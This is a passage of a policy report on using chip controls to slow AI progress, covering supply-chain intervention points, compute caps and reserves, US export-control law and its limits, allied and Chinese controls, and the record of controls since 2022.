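- Inspectors can detect large-scale AI work, because it needs thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power.
- The owner of a chip can exclude other people from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the American government failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.
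- Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, while there is no good measure of a researcher's talent.
- Very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines needed to produce them.

Some of the market shares behind the last point are out of date. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90 per cent, and Google, AMD and the AI laboratories now offer more competition. But TSMC still manufactures most of the competing designs and depends on ASML's machines, so manufacturing remains concentrated.

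These properties show that governments could control chips, but not that chips are what limits AI progress. Sastry and colleagues also point out that some dangerous systems may need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, used about a hundredth as much training compute as GPT-4.

### Points of intervention

In practice, a government would restrict particular goods or services instead of freezing all computing power. The table shows what would happen if each restriction worked as intended. The times are rough judgements, based on how long it takes to design and make chips and train models.

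| What the government restricts | Loop it affects | When AI progress slows | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design tools (EDA software) | Chip technology | After two years or more | Production of existing designs; software loop |
| Technical knowledge | Chip technology | After several years | Work based on what engineers already know; software loop |
| Lithography machines | Chip technology and chip production | After several years | Fabs that already have machines; software loop |
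| High-bandwidth memory | Chip production | After several months to a year | Installed accelerators; chips that use other memory |
| Finished chips | All three, because AI gets less computing power | After several months | All installed chips |
| Cloud access (renting chips in another company's data centre) | Mainly software | Within days or weeks | The customer's own chips; other cloud providers |
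| Electricity | All three, because AI gets less computing power | At once for existing data centres, after years for new ones | Data centres with their own power, or in other countries |

Restrictions early in the supply chain take years to work because fabs can keep making existing chip designs. Their effects can last a long time, since a country without ASML's machines would need many years to develop its own. Restrictions on finished chips or cloud access work sooner but are easier to get around. A company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them, and one that loses its cloud provider may find another.

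If AI software can keep accelerating without more chips, most of these restrictions would come too late, because only limits on cloud access and electricity apply to chips that are already installed.

### Denying chips to a rival or slowing down at home

Export controls can weaken a rival's loops while leaving the exporting country's own loops intact, or perhaps even strengthening them. While memory is scarce, an accelerator that a company can't sell abroad can go to a laboratory at home, so the world may have just as many chips as before.

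If acceleration needs both loops, strict export controls could prevent it in the rival country while it continues in the exporting country. If software can accelerate alone, a rival with enough installed chips could also accelerate, though from a lower level. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls also encourage a rival to use larger numbers of slower chips and to build its own supply chain. If the rival succeeds, later controls will have less effect.

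A government that wants to slow AI development at home has to limit the chips its own companies receive. Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to do this without endorsing either. One is a quota on the number of AI chips that companies may produce each year. A quota would raise prices for everyone, discourage investment in new fabs, and give the government no control over who gets the chips. It would also have to account for computing power, because each new generation of chips is more powerful.

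The other is a compute reserve. A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices and release them gradually. In one example, the reserve reviews the state of AI safety every six months. If progress seems too fast, it lets buyers have half the chips they ordered and keeps the rest for at least another six months. If computing capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, holding back half of the new chips all year would reduce the growth to 1.75-fold. Fabs would keep their customers, so companies would still have a reason to build more. But the reserve would be expensive, its chips would lose value as better ones came out, and it would give a few officials great power over an industry.

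Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a reserve could only slow AI progress. Total computing power would still grow, and developers would keep their existing chips and go on improving their algorithms. A country that slowed down alone might also achieve little, because its rivals could carry on.

### How fast better algorithms erode a cap

A government might instead limit the compute a developer can use to train one model. A fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite yearly rates of improvement ranging from 1.5-fold for small training runs to threefold for the main phase of training and tenfold for all methods together.

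The table shows what these rates would mean if a cap held training compute at today's level. A 1,000-fold rise in effective compute corresponds to a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The last column assumes that training compute would keep growing fivefold a year without the cap.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute after 3 years (today = 1) | After 5 years | Years to a 1,000-fold rise with the cap | Without the cap |
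|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 | 7.6 | 17 | 3.4 |
| 3-fold | 27 | 243 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The cap delays the next big jump by nearly four years if growth is threefold a year, but by little more than one year if it is tenfold. The true rate could lie anywhere in this range. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates growth of 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

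To prevent the jump altogether, the government would have to keep lowering the cap, which would bring many more developers under the rules. Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that renting enough H100s to train a model with GPT-4's compute would cost about $100 million, which only large companies could afford. Even if chips got no cheaper, an equally capable model would cost about $3.7 million after three years if efficiency tripled each year, and $100,000 if it grew tenfold each year. The cap would then have to cover universities and small firms, but Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from compute governance to protect privacy and limit the economic harm.

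A cap can still hold back the most advanced models as long as larger training runs keep improving results, but it can't keep a particular capability out of reach for long.

The table assumes that the cap doesn't affect research. Efficiency might grow more slowly under a cap because developers could no longer use ideas that only help in very large runs. It might instead grow faster if AI did more of the research. If the software loop can accelerate on its own, the cap would lose its effect more quickly each year.

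### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues examined the case in which better algorithms can't make up for a shortage of compute. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a person would need. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months.

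The forecast assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. If it grows more slowly, efficiency does too. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each use a fixed share of a laboratory's research compute. Since both the time horizon and compute had grown at steady rates, they concluded that:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

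If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon therefore takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute growth begins to slow around 2028. The researchers assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that computing power per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, AI agents would be able to do month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

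Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, although the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. If that effect is real, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. When human researchers were included in the model, halving compute growth had a slightly smaller effect, reducing growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

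The assumption about experimental compute matters much more. It rules out a software loop that accelerates on its own, so the forecast can't show whether a chip restriction would stop one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, predicts a smaller slowdown because companies would respond by investing more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours.

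More recent data fit the forecast poorly. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. Epoch AI's figures show no matching rise in the growth of training compute, so training compute probably doesn't explain the speed-up. Newer models also use more compute for inference, which Whitfill and colleagues left out, and this may be one reason. A chip restriction would limit inference too, but if better algorithms caused much of the speed-up, the restriction would slow progress less than the forecast suggests.

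## What does the law let governments restrict in the chip supply chain?

Governments have strong legal powers over chips that cross a border but weak powers over chips used domestically. American export law covers accelerators, the machines and software for making them, and much of the related technical knowledge. It also applies to many products that never enter the United States. But Congress has never passed a law to limit how many chips an American company may use in the United States or how much AI research it may do there. Laws on emergencies, defence production, electricity and land use could fill only part of that gap.

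### Licences and lists

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In the U.S. Code, *§ 4812. Authority of the President* requires the president to control exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country of items under American jurisdiction. The Act also lets the president control what Americans do anywhere in the world, but only in connection with a short list of dangers, which includes nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical weapons and foreign intelligence services but not AI research.

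The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the Act through regulations and two main lists. One of them, the Commerce Control List, describes goods, software and technology. It classifies accelerators by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main cut-off of 4,800. A chip that does 4-bit operations at twice the speed has the same TPP, so moving to shorter numbers doesn't by itself change whether a chip needs a licence.

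The Entity List names companies and other organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, even with many goods that anyone else could buy freely. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department added seven South-East Asian companies to the list on 23 November 2026, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer.

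When an export requires a licence, BIS can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. Section 4815 of the U.S. Code requires BIS to refuse if the export would seriously harm the American defence industry, for example by making an item that the Defense Department is likely to buy less available. This test could be powerful in a chip shortage, but it protects only items produced in the United States, which leaves out accelerators made in Taiwan.

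### Goods made abroad with American technology

The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to some goods made entirely abroad. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* can cover a product that is the direct result of specified American technology or software, such as a chip designed with controlled tools. It can also cover a product from a factory whose essential equipment is itself the direct result of such technology.

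The second way reaches further. An accelerator designed by a European company without American help and made in a Taiwanese fab can still fall under American law if one essential machine in that fab is based on specified American technology. Leading fabs all use American equipment, so in practice few advanced accelerators fall outside American law.

BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists several versions of the rule, each with its own products and its own destinations or users. The version for national-security goods applies only to certain groups of countries, but the one for advanced computing chips applies to every destination. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

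American jurisdiction doesn't automatically mean that a sale needs a licence. That depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the use.

### An American accelerator made in Taiwan

If an American company designs an accelerator as powerful as the H100, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and ships it from there directly to a third country, the chip never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule still covers it, and its total processing performance (TPP) puts it on the Commerce Control List.

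TSMC has its own duties before it hands over the chip. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and later changes, a fab must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator unless it can show otherwise, for example because the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. The presumption makes it harder for a customer to pass off an accelerator order as a phone chip. A well-known American designer should have little trouble overcoming it. Designers based outside Taiwan and a group of trusted countries can no longer qualify as authorized, which affects Israeli companies in particular, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

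The buyer then decides the outcome. Before November 2026, exporters needed licences for about 40 countries and, anywhere in the world, for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other states, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Applied to the example, the rules give these results:

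| Buyer | American licence required? |
|---|---|
| German company serving European customers | No |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| Malaysian company with a data centre in Malaysia | Yes |
| American company with a data centre in Malaysia | No, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports |
| German data centre that will rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes |

A chip can therefore go to Germany without a licence and still need one later if the buyer resells it or changes how it is used. Taiwan also has its own export licensing law, so the same shipment may need permission from two governments.

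### When knowledge counts as an export

Technical knowledge can leave a country without any goods moving, so BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines release to include a conversation, or letting someone look at equipment that reveals the technology. If a Chinese engineer in California reads a confidential file on how to make a controlled product, the employer may need the same licence as if it had sent the file to Beijing. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

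The rule has gaps. It covers source code but not object code, the machine-readable version. It requires a licence only if BIS controls that technology for the person's country. When BIS tightened its chip rules in 2023, it exempted deemed exports from some of the new requirements.

If an AI design agent trained on a company's chip designs explains a controlled process to a foreign user, that appears to count as a release, because the definition depends on what the user learns, not on whether a person or a program explains it. The definition is harder to apply when the agent returns only a finished circuit, because the circuit may or may not reveal how to develop or make a controlled chip.

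The export regulations do not cover published information or the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to share openly. BIS can control a secret manufacturing recipe, but not a training method that a company has lawfully published. Export controls can therefore slow the spread of a method only while its inventors keep it secret, and much of what drives the software loop reaches other laboratories through papers and open code.

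### Are code, chip designs and model weights speech?

Two American court cases from the 1990s tested whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. Both concerned encryption software, which then required an export licence.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in his favour in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. It found that source code could express ideas and that the export licensing system gave officials too much discretion without guaranteeing a prompt court decision. But the court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the court never issued a second ruling. *Bernstein* is therefore not a binding precedent, although people often cite it as one.

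The other case, *Junger v. Daley*, did produce a lasting judgment. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In 2000 the appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules. It noted that code also performs functions, which the government may have good security reasons to regulate.

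Among chip designs, the argument is strongest for RTL code, which engineers read and discuss much as programmers do source code. It is weaker for the final layout file, which is mainly a set of manufacturing instructions for a fab. A finished accelerator is an ordinary product, and neither case gives its maker a right to sell it abroad.

Lawyers can apply the cases to model weights, the parameters of a trained model, in two ways. They can argue that publishing weights is speech because researchers study them, modify them and use them to test claims in papers. They can also argue that nobody reads weights to learn an idea, and that people share them mainly so that a computer can run the model. A court that took the second view could still apply some First Amendment protection, but it would probably be more willing to accept a narrow security restriction. A rule against sending secret weights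 to a foreign customer would also be easier to defend than a rule against publication.

The question is less urgent than it was. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the control in November 2026. A future government could restore the control.

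### Renting a chip instead of buying it

The November 2026 rule is the first to apply American export controls broadly to cloud access. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS applies this threshold to the combined total of linked data centres that share workloads.

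Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek-V3's training run, which used 2,048 chips of about the same speed, would take about 2.7 times as long on 750. The limit would slow a company like DeepSeek but might not stop it, and would still allow many smaller experiments. A company might also rent from several unlinked data centres.

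The rule can affect chips that are already in use. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the operator needs a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres already renting chips this way have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. BIS exempts computing for recommendation systems in online shops and social media, but not for systems that generate new content.

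This rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip located in the United States, because the chip has not been exported. It also doesn't limit what an American laboratory does with chips in its own overseas data centres, as long as the laboratory isn't providing the computing power to companies from the listed countries.

It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to regulate cloud access in this way. One argument that it does is that BIS's regulations treat a change in how a chip is used as a transfer within a country, and Congress gave the president power over such transfers, including those by foreign persons. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls".

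The case against BIS is that nobody ships a chip, program or design when a customer rents computing time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself used to take this view in its guidance. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it explicit power over cloud access, which suggests it thought it needed such a bill. The House of Representatives passed the bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), but it has not become law.

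BIS can license the export of chips that have not yet left the United States, so its legal position on them is stronger than it is when a foreign company merely takes on a new customer for chips it bought years ago.

### Who can challenge the rules?

Companies can challenge most federal regulations in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public and lets courts overturn unlawful or arbitrary decisions. The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts export controls from most of that Act, including its sections on judicial review. The exemption dates back at least to the Export Administration Act, an earlier law under which licensing decisions were "final and unreviewable," according to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body.

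A company can still argue that a rule violates the constitution, contest a penalty, or claim that BIS acted entirely outside its legal powers. The last of these rarely works. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

If a court does reach the question of BIS's powers, two recent Supreme Court judgments would help a data-centre operator argue that a power over "transfers" does not include renting. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that a president's emergency power to "regulate" imports did not include imposing tariffs. BIS could reply that *Loper Bright* was based on the Administrative Procedure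 Act, from which export controls are largely exempt, and that courts have traditionally given the government more discretion on national security.

The State Department tried to widen that room in March 2025 by declaring all agency efforts to control international trade a "foreign affairs function", another ground for exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports lawyers' view that courts would have the final word. The declaration adds little for export controls, which already have their own exemption, but could matter more for other trade measures.

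### The ban on export taxes

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress has also forbidden BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application. Both limits became relevant in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in connection with their export licences.

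Critics consider a government charge on chip export revenue to be an export tax, which the US Constitution bans. The Supreme Court has interpreted the ban strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996) it rejected a tax on insurance for exported goods. In *United States v. United States Shoe* (1998) it rejected a harbour charge based on the value of exports, because the charge did not match the cost of the services exporters received. A charge set as a percentage of revenue also does not match the cost of services.

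Defenders can argue that the payments were not a tax because the companies agreed to them. They can also point out that the constitutional ban covers exports "from any State". A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China never leaves an American state, so the ban might not apply to it, even when American export law covers the chip through the foreign direct product rule. The ban on licence fees would still apply.

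In January 2026 President Trump instead imposed a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced chips entering the United States, including Nvidia's H200, which he had agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy. Chips for China had to pass through the United States for testing, so the tariff applied to them. A tariff on imports is normally lawful, but critics can argue that this one is in effect a tax on exports, because it was designed to fall on goods passing through to a foreign buyer. A court may not settle the question soon, because Nvidia had little reason to sue while the payments gave it access to a large market, and it has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

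### Bills before Congress

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. None had become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | What it would restrict |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, and Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad |
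| Chip Security Act | Exports of advanced AI chips without a way to track their location or monitor inventories |
| Match Act | Sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by companies in allied countries |

Accounts of the AI Overwatch Act differ because its text has changed. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described a version with a permanent ban. An earlier version would have given Congress 30 days to block individual licences by passing a joint resolution. This would have been a weak check, because a president who wanted a sale to go ahead could veto the resolution.

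The bill's provisions on remote access would do the most to clarify BIS's uncertain powers. If Congress explicitly authorises controls on cloud access, companies will find it much harder to argue that BIS has exceeded its authority. All three bills concern chips or equipment abroad, so none would cap the growth of AI computing in the United States.

### Why export law stops at home

Export law applies to transfers out of the United States and between or within foreign countries. If Google moves a million TPUs from a warehouse in Texas to a laboratory in California, that isn't an export, so BIS couldn't use its export powers to limit the size of Google's training runs or the number of AI agents that do research there. The deemed-export rule might affect which employees see the chip designs, but not how many chips those employees use.

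Congress could pass a domestic cap, because the Constitution lets it regulate commerce between states, which clearly includes the market for chips and data centres. Without a new law, a president would have to rely on older powers that Congress created for other purposes. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, so an appeal to national security alone would probably fail.

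The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from outside the United States. The transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A president could use the law against a foreign buyer of American computing power, but it is poorly suited to restricting an American company that trains a model on its own chips in its own data center.

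The Defense Production Act seems closer to a domestic cap, because it lets the president put defence orders first and allocate materials and facilities. The more natural reading is that the Act exists to get the government what it needs, though supporters of a broader reading could argue that "national defense" includes control of a dangerous technology. The Act also permits general control of a civilian market only when a material is scarce and essential to defence, and the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption. That might justify sending scarce accelerators to the military first, but it is a poor basis for leaving them unused. President Biden used the Act's separate information-gathering powers in an order requiring reports about very large training runs, which President Trump withdrew in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress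 renews them.

Import law may offer a president a more direct route, because most advanced accelerators come from Taiwan. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the legal basis for the January 2026 tariff, lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. In principle, a president could replace the tariff with a quota to limit the supply of new chips to American laboratories. But Congress wrote section 232 mainly out of concern about dependence on foreign suppliers, and a court might not let a president use it to slow AI. A quota would also not cover chips made in the United States or chips already installed.

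### Electricity and land

State and local governments have more everyday power over data centres than the federal government does. States regulate retail electricity sales, and cities and counties decide what companies can build on a site. They can refuse a grid connection or planning permission for reasons such as an overloaded grid or a water shortage, without having to show that AI is dangerous.

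Texas, for example, paused data-centre approvals in August 2026. The state is unusually free to act because most of its grid is separate from the rest of the country's and largely outside the federal electricity regulator's authority. A 2025 Texas law also allows the grid operator to cut power to some large new users in an emergency. A temporary pause doesn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation, as the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a case about a 32-month building ban.

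Such a pause, however, has serious limits as a way to slow AI. It delays new sites but does not affect data centres that are already approved or running, and companies can build in another state. Officials must also use their powers for the purpose the law gave them. A regulator can limit connections to protect the grid, but if it approved an aluminium smelter and rejected an AI laboratory with the same demand, the laboratory would have a good argument that the decision was arbitrary.

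Federal policy currently favours construction. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a law that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, limits who can sue to stop them and reduces courts' power to block construction (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The law also requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own power supply. This requirement could make data centres more expensive, but it doesn't limit their size.

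### Why the United States needs its allies

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States claim authority over goods made by ASML, Tokyo Electron, SK Hynix and TSMC, but American officials can't inspect a Dutch factory or stop a ship in a Japanese port. They can threaten to cut a company off from American parts, software and customers. Controls are easier to enforce when foreign governments cooperate, and the Export Control Reform Act directs the president to seek that cooperation.

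Each ally acts under its own law:

| Country | Main legal basis | What it can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU dual-use regulation and a national order on chipmaking equipment | ASML's advanced lithography machines and related technology |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Chipmaking equipment, materials and technology |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act and rules on strategic high-tech goods | Chips and equipment, and sales to listed companies |
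| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act and a law protecting industrial technology | Equipment, memory chips and sensitive memory technology |

The EU regulation lets a member state add national controls for reasons of public security. The Dutch government used this power in 2023 to require licences for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, which are less advanced than its extreme-ultraviolet ones, and later widened the rule. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its own control list the same year. The Dutch government decides its own licence applications, and neither it nor Japan has to agree with Washington about every machine or customer.

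The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, works by consensus. Russia is a member and can block additions to the control lists. This is one reason the United States has negotiated with small groups of allies instead.

*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended BIS's reach over foreign-made chip equipment but exempted exports from a list of countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan. The Match Act would put more pressure on those countries by requiring the American government to apply its own controls to allied companies after a period of negotiation. Servicing of existing machines is a sensitive point because a machine that ASML no longer maintains will gradually become less useful. An earlier version of the bill would have banned servicing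 of restricted tools, while the current one would require American permission. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the bill as requiring allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, but Congress can't give orders to foreign governments and can only make it costly for their companies to keep selling.

### Trade law and its security exception

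Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban or ration exports in most circumstances, so they rely on a security exception for chip controls. The exception, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, allows a country to take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, in connection with nuclear materials, military supplies, or war and other emergencies in international relations.

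The United States argues that each country decides for itself when the WTO's security exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019, a panel reviewing Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could check whether an emergency existed, although a country has wide freedom to choose its response. In 2022, another panel rejected the American defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no such emergency.

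Chip controls have a better claim to the WTO's security exception than steel tariffs do, since armed forces use advanced computing and the exception covers goods that indirectly supply a military. The claim is weaker when a country restricts ordinary commercial chips to protect its own industry. China began a WTO dispute over the American chip controls in December 2022, but a ruling would have little immediate force. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear appeals since 2019, so a losing country can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

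A limit on domestic chip use would raise fewer problems under trade law if it applied equally to American and foreign companies. A quota on chip imports or exports would need an exception to trade rules, even if the government's aim was to slow AI everywhere.

### China's own controls

China has built a similar legal system. Its Export Control Law of 2020 requires licences for listed goods and technology, lets the government name restricted buyers, and allows countermeasures against countries that misuse export controls against China. Regulations on dual-use goods followed in 2024. China dominates the refining of critical minerals, an early part of the chip supply chain, and has used this system to control their export. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for seven rare earths in April 2025.

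In October 2025, China adopted its own version of a foreign direct product rule. Some foreign-made products would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China would have reviewed applications case by case if they involved advanced logic chips, advanced memory or the equipment to make them. A month later, it suspended these measures for a year as part of a truce with the United States.

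China's minerals rules could take months to affect chip production, because a fab needs only small amounts of many materials, may hold stocks, and can sometimes find another supplier. But the licences cover inputs for equipment and chips that Western companies use themselves, so China could slow the chip production loop in the United States and its allies. American export law, including its controls on accelerators, has no power to slow that loop at home.

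## What have chip export controls achieved so far?

Export controls have left Chinese AI developers with fewer and slower chips than their American competitors, yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. One reason is that Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in other countries, which American rules did not clearly prohibit until November 2026. The controls also changed almost every year, and the US government gave up one of the strongest after 40 days in exchange for minerals, so it is hard to judge what steady controls would do.

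### Four years of changing rules

BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022 to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them.

| Date | What the American government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send China the A100, the H100 and advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
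| October 2023 | Extended the controls to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20, a much slower chip |
| December 2024 | Added HBM and more equipment | Chinese companies had already built up stocks |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Washington agreed to allow sales that summer, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying |
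| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 licences case by case | Beijing let in very few |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 to China |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could slow the links and keep selling. With the H20, it instead cut the calculating speed to about 15 per cent of an H100's. But the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it useful for inference.

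The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Exporters could send China at most half as many H200s as they shipped to American customers, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express). The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, but this time the Chinese government held up the sales because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips. In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

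By November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of sales of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to October. If each chip sold for $25,000, which is Epoch AI's estimate for an H100, that would cover fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the 600,000 as sales, or the reported figure is too high.

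Nvidia did not explain why it stopped selling the H200 to China (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). The company had also asked to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, but the US government never agreed. President Trump suggested in November that he might allow this in two or three years, when Blackwell is no longer the most advanced generation (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, it would ban such sales for at least 18 months.

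### Forty days without design software

In May 2025 the United States tried to cut Chinese chip designers off from electronic design automation (EDA) tools. This is the most direct test so far of interrupting the chip technology loop at the design stage. It would also have denied those designers the AI agents that EDA companies build into their tools.

BIS imposed the licence requirement by writing to companies individually, which is faster than publishing a rule. Cadence's letter was dated 23 May and Synopsys received one on 29 May, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Germany's Siemens, the third large supplier, also stopped serving Chinese customers, and smaller EDA companies faced the same restrictions. For Siemens, the letters covered two broad categories of design software and related technical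 knowledge. A 2022 control had applied only to software for designing the most advanced type of transistor.

The three large suppliers held more than 70 per cent of the Chinese EDA market, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. They also had a lot to lose, since China provided about 16 per cent of Synopsys's revenue and 12 per cent of Cadence's, according to The Edge Singapore. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecast for the year on the day it received its letter (Synopsys, 2025).

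Washington imposed the restriction in response to a dispute over rare earths, which go into the magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. American officials thought China was approving rare earth exports too slowly, in violation of the trade truce the two countries had agreed in Geneva earlier in May. Talks in London in June did not end the EDA restriction immediately, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). In a deal completed later that month, China agreed to approve rare earth exports to the United States, and the United States agreed to lift its restrictions on EDA software, jet engines and ethane (KVIA). BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, 40 days after the first. Siemens restored full access at once, while Synopsys and Cadence needed longer.

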